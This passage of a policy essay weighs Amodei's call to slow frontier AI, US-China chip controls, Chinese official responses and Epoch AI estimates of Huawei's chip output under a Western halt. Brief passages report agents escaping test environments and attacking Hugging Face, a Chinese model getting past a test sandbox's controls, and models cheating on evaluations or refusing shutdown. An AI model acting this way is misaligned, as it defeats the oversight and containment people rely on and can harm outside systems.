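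The case also rests on the dangers of a Chinese lead. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He expects Chinese projects to take risks with the control of AI that American companies are carefully preventing. Even if they avoided those risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic also warns of mass repression, and Feith worries that AI would let a government track and coerce its citizens individually.

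Amodei's claim that Chinese labs are less careful is the weaker of his two reasons. He writes that incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese labs may still be less careful, but his essay gives American readers little reason to feel safe with American labs.

The military claim is harder to dismiss. Bauschard replies that drones also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers, but China has plenty of factories. His better objection is that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes that China's AI will obey the state. I don't think these two views contradict each other.

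Which country has the best AI matters a great deal if AI stays under control, and much less if it doesn't. How long to slow down should therefore depend on how likely we are to lose control. Amodei's rule depends only on the size of the lead, so it would allow the same slowdown whether the chance of losing control was 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

### Restricting now and negotiating later

Amodei says that pacing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, but he wants to keep restricting China's chip industry while he seeks it. In Part 2 he describes his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom ABC News quotes, says the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like on those terms. Chinese officials accused Amodei of fearmongering. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser,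 warns in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that stressing the controls trades room to negotiate for material leverage.

Defenders of the plan answer that the American lead would give Beijing a reason to negotiate. China has little reason to accept a limit if it expects to overtake the United States, but if it expects to remain behind, it could gain from a limit that stops the United States from pulling further away. Denying China chips and tools keeps it behind. Chhabra cites Xi Jinping's call to the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" as a sign that Beijing knows it is behind. He and McGuire both describe the controls as leverage, although they want to use it to keep the United States ahead.

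The September hotline somewhat supports this answer, since China agreed to it while the controls were in force. But a hotline requires much less of Beijing than a limit on its factories would.

To use its export controls as leverage, Washington would also have to be willing to relax them. If it kept its controls on chips and tools throughout the talks, it could offer only to restrain its own companies. That offer might matter a lot in a negotiation over production, because Nvidia makes so much more than Huawei. But China would have to accept a cap on its output while restrictions on its tools continued, which would amount to agreeing to stay behind.

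Beijing may not want some of what Washington could offer, either. Feith notes that China had received no H200s by April 2026, months after Trump allowed their sale, and suggests that some officials may want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips. Beijing would probably prefer access to tools, but that is the offer McGuire would be least willing to make. China also has leverage. Feith says the administration shelved a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese firms after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

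A lead could also frighten Beijing into acting. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The precedent Amodei mentions, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War, gives his argument little support because the Soviet Union entered those talks in 1969, when it had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles.

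If the lead does give Washington bargaining power, the treaty drafters have a stronger case for negotiating soon. Amodei's plan leaves room for early talks on chip production, since he says its three steps need not happen strictly in order.

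## What Beijing says about limits on AI

Beijing responded quickly to Amodei's essay. Chinese officials and state newspapers said a lot about American motives and the dangers of AI, but almost nothing about the pace of AI development. In its two answers in September 2026, the foreign ministry mentioned neither chips nor computing power.

### The foreign ministry's two answers

On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, a Reuters reporter asked about it at the ministry's regular press conference. The reporter raised the call to slow frontier development, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had endorsed, and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI matters to the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that "fear-mongering,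 confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, in Xinhua's English wording (*Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

Guo was answering the second part of the question. He objected to the talk of a Chinese threat and did not address the slowdown. Some newspapers still took his answer as a refusal. The headline of a Russian report that relays Bloomberg, Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), states that China rejected the calls. Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reproduces the Chinese text, in which Guo neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown.

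Bloomberg then asked the ministry to elaborate, and to say how China assessed the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. Guo's answer of 15 September didn't mention biological weapons. He said that because AI is developing so fast, it is all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) translates it. Amodei also observes that AI is developing fast, but he wants to slow development until the safeguards catch up, whereas Guo wants to strengthen the safeguards faster.

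In the same answer, Guo said that China gives equal weight to development and security, that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. His position counts against a slowdown arranged among American companies and, taken literally, against a production cap designed by Washington and Beijing alone, as in the MIRI draft. The If Anyone Builds It treaty, with its council of fifteen, is closer to Guo's stated preference.

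Beijing still has room to accept a limit, since its spokesman never ruled one out. Bloomberg, as cited by Vedomosti, judges that the Chinese authorities see AI as important to economic growth and to their rivalry with Washington, and show no readiness to slow down voluntarily. Under a treaty, however, China would slow down in exchange for the United States doing the same, and Guo's answers don't address such a deal.

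### The charge that America would choke China first

State newspapers were much blunter. On 13 September the Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's official newspaper, People's Daily, published an editorial calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial said that an apparently rational statement about safety concealed an agenda against China. It said Amodei would first strangle Chinese development to widen the technological gap, and only then negotiate with Beijing over a slowdown. As evidence, it cited the ban on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights, the parameters that hold what a model has learned.

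The editorial is mostly right about the sequence. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while he seeks cooperation, and he expects his measures, if governments carry them out well, to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. A Chinese official could reasonably expect to negotiate from a weaker position each year. The charge of concealment is less fair, because Amodei openly sets out and defends the controls.

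China Daily, another state newspaper, complained that the coordination Amodei, Altman and Musk had in mind was like a club drafting its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The comparison overstates China's exclusion, since Amodei does want talks with China. But under his plan, democratic countries would mostly settle their standards first. Beijing could make the same complaint about a cap on chip production if it saw the formula only after it was finished.

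The commerce ministry went further than the foreign ministry. Stan reports that it called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry was treating one executive's essay as national policy, a day after Trump had dismissed the idea of slowing down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who explain away the contradiction by saying that Trump's officials and the AI companies disagree about method but share the aim of holding China back. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that a leader struggling to keep its lead would like all the others to slow down.

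This theory is hard to refute because it fits whatever Americans say about the pace of AI. But Ma makes one prediction that a production cap could test, that American companies want others to slow down while they press ahead. A cap that closed Nvidia's production lines along with Huawei's, and let Chinese inspectors confirm it, would cost American companies a great deal, so it would be difficult to describe as a trick to hold back China alone.

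The Global Times also warned that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. Treaty advocates make much the same argument about superintelligence, but the newspaper was arguing against export controls and proposed no limit of its own.

### Why a freeze can look like an export control

If Washington offered to freeze chip technology on both sides, the freeze would hold SMIC roughly where American controls are trying to hold it now. The controls don't prohibit Chinese engineers from developing their own lithography machines, and their government encourages them to do so. Under a freeze, that work could breach an agreement China had signed.

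A rate limit could affect the quantity of chips much as export controls do. By Epoch AI's production estimates, if Nvidia and Huawei both had to stay at their 2026 output, Nvidia would add more than 25 times as much computing power as Huawei each year of the agreement. A halt would look less like an export control because Nvidia would have to stop production too, but the United States would keep its much larger stock of existing chips.

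Chinese officials already classify restrictions on computing power as a danger. In the cyberspace regulator's magazine, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, lists six risks from AI, summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The fourth is that countries with an advantage in theory, model design and computing power use it to keep others from importing advanced technology. Chen says they do this through entity lists, technology controls and closed standards, in the name of national security.

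The Chinese government's new safety framework lists supply interruptions caused by other countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI, meaning risks in the technology itself, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. An American who proposed restricting chips to make AI safer would therefore be recommending something close to what is listed in Chinese documents as a safety risk. A cap that China had agreed to would not be imposed from outside, but Beijing would want to be sure of that before signing.

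Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures may have legitimate grounds in security or intellectual property, but that they easily turn into competition policy if people come to judge them by whether they delay Chinese AI. By that test, a cap would need to reduce a danger that both countries face and require both to give something up. Proposals that left the export controls in place would probably fail that test, because China would be under both the cap and the controls while the United States was under only the cap.

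Control over the agreement also matters. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other cannot establish a "tech chokepoint" over it. The MIRI draft would give each country a chokepoint over the other, because each government could veto approval of the monitoring at the other's factories. A diplomat might call that balanced, but an official who has spent years trying to free Chinese factories from the need for American permission might disagree.

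A well-designed cap could address some of these reasons for suspicion. Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University, whom Lianhe Zaobao also interviewed, says that China cares about the safety of AI models but objects when outsiders treat its AI development as the threat. He and Sun both think the two countries need at least minimal cooperation, but that the difficulty is how lopsided the Americans' idea of it is.

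### How seriously officials take loss of control

The best evidence that Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI is the new edition of guidance on AI risks from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 released it on the day of Guo's first answer, at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that the committee worked with research institutes and companies, guided by the cyberspace regulator, and that earlier editions came out in 2024 and 2025.

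TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI has begun to improve itself and that this is accelerating its progress. The committee calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Amodei gives almost the same reason for slowing down. The committee also makes preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, the framework covers the possibility that advanced AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. OhmyNews adds that the new edition discusses actual cases of models cheating on evaluations or refusing commands to shut down.

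The committee still calls innovation and development the first priority, and does not recommend slowing down. The framework's contents page lists supervised test environments, safety guidelines for developers and a system for managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. No section is devoted to limiting computing power. Officials turn the committee's guidance into national standards and then into rules for particular industries, so a later document could still contain such a limit. But the framework's approach throughout is to control what AI systems do, while a production cap would control how much hardware exists to run them.

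Regulators have taken the same approach. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters explainer in The Standard, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users must keep the final say over its decisions. The authorities are also drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the first in the world.

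On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July. The Standard reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got past the controls of a test environment, at the UK AI Security Institute in August.

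Chen's article is weaker evidence than the framework, although people often mention the two together. HK01's summary of it lists six risks, and none of them is AI escaping human control. They include hostile propaganda, leaks of secrets through foreign AI products, disruption of social governance, AI in warfare and cyberattacks. Chen names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that make it much easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. He fears what people, especially foreigners, would do with AI, and that fear could lead a government to build faster as easily as to accept limits.

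Scientists' concerns go further, as Andrew Yao's warning about existential risk shows. Tse says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. OhmyNews draws a sharper contrast between the governments, saying that Americans fear technology escaping human control while China's government fears it escaping the order of state and society. This describes Chen's article well but is too neat, since the framework's preface plainly expresses the fear that OhmyNews attributes to Americans.

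Reuters concludes in The Standard that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable. If that is right, their view matters more to a production cap than any editorial. A government that takes loss of control seriously but expects standards, testing and state supervision to prevent it has little reason to give up chips. To persuade Beijing, advocates of a cap would have to show that those measures will fail, or that AI is advancing faster than the measures are. They could start with the committee's own worry about speed.

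### What the summits of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, attended the first two summits. Trade took up much of the agenda. Over those two summits, the leaders agreed on a board to negotiate tariff cuts, and China promised to buy American farm goods.

The September summit created a regular forum for discussing AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the forum is to cover "risks and benefits" and that its next meeting was due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but Berkowitz notes that the White House left unclear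 which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to disclose. This could matter because, if a company had contained a swarm of agents, one government might consider it an incident to report while the other considered it a trade secret.

A foreign reporter later asked Guo whether China had changed its position. The reporter said that Beijing had favoured broad multilateral rules, but that the new arrangement looked more like the narrow American approach, with its focus on safety and warnings. According to China Review News Agency's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通*, Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, but said that China was also willing to talk with the United States through an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which he described as part of a relationship built on respect, fairness and reciprocity. His answer shows that China's preference for the United Nations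 need not prevent a bilateral deal, at least a modest one.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, so it rests on Bessent's account.

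The understanding has some basis in each side's fears, since Chen's article describes AI moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a central one. But the understanding has no definitions, so a person who approves every AI recommendation within seconds would still count as involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He argues that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make.

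Berkowitz, The Straits Times and VOA report no AI terms that limit training, computing power or chip production. Like Beijing, Trump has been reluctant to accept limits. In September he said that he did not want to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would not expect chips to come up yet, since their hypothetical path reaches chip production only in its third stage. If the governments wrote down the Shenzhen understanding, it could become a small part of the joint declaration that begins that path. They might find it easier to add the no-first-use promise on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Chen writes that American models have made China's critical infrastructure more vulnerable to attack, and Sun advises starting with limited, verifiable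 risks that neither side wants. But neither government could easily verify such a promise, and chip factories on both sides would keep running as before.

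## How much computing power China could add while others stood still

If Western factories stopped or slowed while China's carried on, the effect would depend on how many AI chips China could make. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's model of Huawei, which Epoch AI believes produces about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing power. Epoch AI compares Huawei with an Nvidia that keeps growing, but Nvidia would not grow under a cap, so a fixed quantity, such as Nvidia's production in 2026, is a better basis for comparison.

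### Where Huawei's chips for 2026 come from

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's own 5.9 million chips would provide as much as 23 million H100s. Epoch AI reached its Huawei estimate by working out how much memory the company could get from each source, then how many chips that memory would be enough for.

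| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

The figures in the last column are Epoch AI's chip counts multiplied by about 0.5 H100e for each 950 and 0.8 for each 910C. The chips with Chinese HBM come to about half a per cent of Nvidia's total.

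Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and puts the whole stockpile at 13 million. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the stockpile reached Huawei, which is about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes a stack. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025, roughly 300,000 of the older 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, would have used about 122 million gigabytes if one chip in five failed in packaging. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in during 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026.

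The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. It infers them from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part in the smuggling, assuming that any revenue above the normal level came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte. Without smuggled HBM, Huawei's total would fall by only 230,000 chips, or about 15 per cent. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei produces no more than 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

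### Why memory is the limit now

CXMT makes ordinary memory in large volumes, but HBM requires extra steps. A factory has to etch vertical channels through each memory die, fill them with copper, grind the wafers thin and stack the dies. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that CXMT could process more than 250,000 memory wafers a month but had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines to HBM.

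SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, then 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's model uses these figures, but assumes that CXMT reaches each rate only at the year's end and that a chip is finished five months after its wafer is started. Together, these two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese HBM by three quarters. The model also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers want more of it. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei will produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's projected output.

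Demand isn't holding Huawei back. Government-supported data centres must now use only domestic chips, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, telling customers that components are scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs into a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

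None of this shows that memory is the scarce component, but Patel and colleagues have better evidence that it is. In trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which suggests that Chinese officials also thought memory was the limit.

Liang and Li call SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. They don't make the same comparison with memory, but they could be right about the 950PR, which needs no HBM. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of the 950's size. If 35 per cent of them work, a wafer yields about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips at two per chip. Huawei's 1.07 million 950s would then need about 3,600 wafers a month, a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity on any published estimate. If only 10 per cent worked, they would need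 about 12,500, and SMIC's wafer supply might well be the limit. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders can't tell whether it is. SMIC as a whole ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, but that figure includes its many older lines.

### Why weaker chips matter more later

Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei if Huawei has only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so the overall gap is nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM with better yields, which narrows the memory gap to 11 to 1. But Nvidia's chips will then do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte, so the overall gap is still about 100 to 1.

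The ratio widens because Nvidia can fit more computing power beside the same amount of memory. Epoch AI expects TSMC's transistors to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030, and Nvidia's packages are also getting bigger. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's main chip of 2028 is 38 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second with 256 gigabytes of memory. The Ascend 960, which Epoch AI expects to be Huawei's main chip that year, should perform about 4 quadrillion.

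Under its published plans, Huawei would roughly double the computing power of its chips with each generation. It has moved the 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, The Straits Times reports, and plans to release the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. Huawei could get more computing power out of its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by pairing less memory with each processor. It would then need more processor dies from SMIC, and wafers rather than memory would limit how much computing power it could produce.

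SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects something similar for the industry as a whole. According to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, he told reporters in November that the supply of AI memory might roughly match demand after the middle of 2028, while computing chips stayed scarce. SMIC sells the chips he expects to be scarce, which gives him some interest in saying so, but his timing fits Epoch AI's.

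Huawei plans to get round SMIC's density limit with LogicFolding, which stacks one processor die on top of another. The first Ascend to use it will be the 990, in 2030. Until then Huawei is practising on phone chips, where mistakes cost less. If 70 per cent of small phone dies work, both dies will work in about half of all pairs. With the same number of defects per square millimetre, both would work in only about 1 per cent of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies, before counting any failures in joining them. LogicFolding could matter a great deal in a halt that lasted well into the 2030s, but it adds almost no computing power before then.

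### Why published estimates look so far apart

Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's total is at least five times as large, but its figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is almost the same. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. Most of the difference between the totals comes from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues thought slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei built the 950PR around it, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes the chip as the main purchase of China's largest technology companies. Patel and colleagues also expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run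 out by the end of 2025, a little sooner than Epoch AI does.

The forecasts of wafer capacity are much more dramatic. China wants to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, and to add another 500,000 by 2030, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware gives these as monthly figures and reports 500,000 as the total for 2030, not an addition. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative.

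The starting points differ by more than a factor of two, perhaps partly because Nikkei's sources described output while Patel and colleagues counted capacity, and new lines take time to fill. The categories also differ. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nanometres and below, which is hard to reconcile with 45,000 at 7 nanometres alone. The two forecasts nearly agree for 2027. The 2030 figure is a target that Nikkei's sources attribute to Chinese planners, and reaching it would take a fivefold expansion after the one now under way.

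If wafers were all that Huawei needed, even the nearer target of 100,000 wafers a month would allow about 30 million chips a year, by the same arithmetic as before and with every wafer devoted to the 950. That is 15 million H100e, or two-thirds of Nvidia's 2026 production. But if those chips were all 950DTs, they would need about 125 times as much HBM as Huawei is likely to get from Chinese factories in 2026. Similarly, Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Even an accurate report about wafers is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can finish.

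Estimates of the final gap are closer together. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it called very aggressive, and still found that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that without chip exports or smuggling the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The range depends on whether it measures the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

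In the Council's figures, Huawei's number of chips doubles but its share halves, because Nvidia grows faster. A cap on Western production would remove that effect, so every Ascend chip Huawei made would narrow the gap.

### A halt and a rate limit, worked through

The calculation below combines Epoch AI's figures with some added assumptions and is not an Epoch AI forecast. Nvidia stands in for all Western producers, and one unit is its 2026 production, 23 million H100e. Under the halt, Western producers make nothing after the end of 2026. Under the rate limit, they keep making one unit a year. Neither restriction applies to China.

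Both paths for Huawei count only chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI gives no year-by-year projection beyond 2026 that includes HBM from other sources, and the 880,000 H100e total for Huawei's 2026 chips includes some that rely on a foreign stockpile that is about to run out. The paths therefore start at about 120,000 H100e in 2026 and reach 1 million in 2028. Growth at a constant rate between those years gives about 350,000 in 2027.

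The paths separate in 2029. On the low path, Huawei's output grows only as fast as CXMT's HBM wafer capacity, which Epoch AI thinks could reasonably reach ten times its end-2026 level by 2030. That would be 300,000 wafer starts a month, triple the end-2028 level, so Huawei's output also triples, to 3 million H100e in 2030.

The high path assumes that Huawei makes 18 million H100e in 2030, the top of the range of 12 million to 18 million in a rough scenario. In that scenario, Chinese memory makers start 2 million wafers a month by the end of the decade and devote 30 per cent of them to HBM. Other estimates of their total capacity reach only 1.4 million wafers a month. The scenario also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications the company hasn't published. Epoch AI assumes that the 980 will perform 16 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second with 384 gigabytes of memory,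 which is half as much memory per operation as the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. If the 980 needed as much memory per operation as that 950DT, the same HBM would support only 6 million to 9 million H100e.

| | Low path | High path |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2027 (million H100e) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2029 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 2030 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Total, 2027–2030 | 6.1 | 23.6 |
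| Total in units of Nvidia's 2026 production | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| Huawei's share of new output under a halt | 100% | 100% |
| Huawei's share in 2030 under the rate limit | 12% | 44% |
| Huawei's share for 2027–2030 under the rate limit | 6% | 20% |

Over a four-year Western halt, Huawei would add as much computing power as Nvidia now produces in three months to a year. The total could also fall below the low path. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 490,000 memory wafers a month in 2030. If 30 per cent of those went to HBM, Huawei's four-year total would be closer to 4 million H100e than 6 million.

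The timing of China's growth matters more than the total. By the end of 2028, Huawei would have added 1.35 million H100e on either path, about three weeks of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei somehow kept making 880,000 H100e a year from all its sources, its two-year total would be less than a month of Nvidia's output. On the high path, Huawei would add about three-quarters of its four-year total in 2030 alone. A two-year Western halt would therefore lose little ground to China, even if China never joined, but a halt of five or six years could lose a great deal. Amodei wants to slow down for an extra year or two, and Huawei would add very little computing power in that time.

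The high path also needs processors. With the 20 per cent gain in density from SMIC's next process, 100,000 wafers a month would produce about 18 million H100e a year, up from about 15 million. Unless yields improved a lot, Huawei would therefore need roughly all the capacity that Nikkei's sources expect China to have within two years, leaving none for phones or other designers. That is possible by 2030, but the high path would require it in addition to the memory.

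### When China would overtake the existing stock

A halt would not remove the chips that Western companies already own. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Nvidia's production for 2026 brings the total to at least 43 million. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese companies can currently use about 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented from foreign clouds. That leaves about 3.6 million in China.

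On the low path, China would have nearly 10 million H100e at the end of 2030. If Huawei then kept producing at its 2030 rate, China would pass 43 million in the early 2040s. On the high path, it would have about 27 million at the end of 2030 and pass 43 million late in 2031. China would overtake sooner on both paths, because these dates assume that chips last forever, and under a halt nobody could replace Western chips that wore out. If most of today's Western chips had worn out by the early 2030s, even the low path could be enough for China to overtake. If China is outside the cap, this is a strong reason to prefer a rate limit that allows replacement over a halt.

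Totals also give little information about who can use the chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough computing power in one laboratory to match the Americans, not how much the whole country has. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, has a little over 1 million H100e. Huawei's output for 2027 and 2028 would fill one data centre of that size, and its output for 2027 to 2030 about five on the low path and about twenty on the high one. But Beijing would also need the chips to run services for its own economy, and it would have to want to build such clusters.

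A Chinese official forecast offers a rough check. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* reports that a deputy head of the China Centre for Information Industry Development, a state research institute, expects the country's AI computing power to reach nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030, up from 2,592 in September 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If these are 16-bit operations, which Chinese official figures usually count, the forecast converts to about 10 million H100e, almost the same as the low path. The forecast includes foreign chips, though, and it may be cautious, because it needs growth of only about 37 per cent a year, after growth of 146 per cent in the past year.

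### What the calculation leaves out

The most obvious omission is chips from other Chinese designers. Epoch AI assigns these designers 25 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 35 per cent in 2028, so China's output would be perhaps a quarter to a half higher than Huawei's. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If that figure is for 2025, Huawei made about half of them, though its chips are probably more powerful than most of the others.

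The paths also omit chips with ordinary memory. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of its 950PR chips a year, that would add about 1.5 million H100e between 2027 and 2030, which is a quarter of the low path's total but a very small share of the high path's. Huawei's published plans up to 2029 don't include more chips of this kind, but a shortage of HBM could lead Huawei to change them.

Google, Amazon and AMD also make AI chips. Counting them would lower Huawei's share under the rate limit. Under a halt, its share would be 100 per cent either way, but counting them would increase the Western stock that China has to overtake.

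A halt could also make more foreign HBM available to Huawei. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell HBM mainly for the kinds of chip that a halt would stop. If governments halted processors but not memory, those firms would have HBM to spare, and Huawei would be eager to buy it. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories can supply to it in 2028. Huawei's output that year rises to about 11 million H100e, nearly half of Nvidia's 2026 production. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale, worth over $40 billion, implausible. It would be more plausible if Huawei were the only large customer left. A Western halt would therefore have to cover HBM as well as processors.

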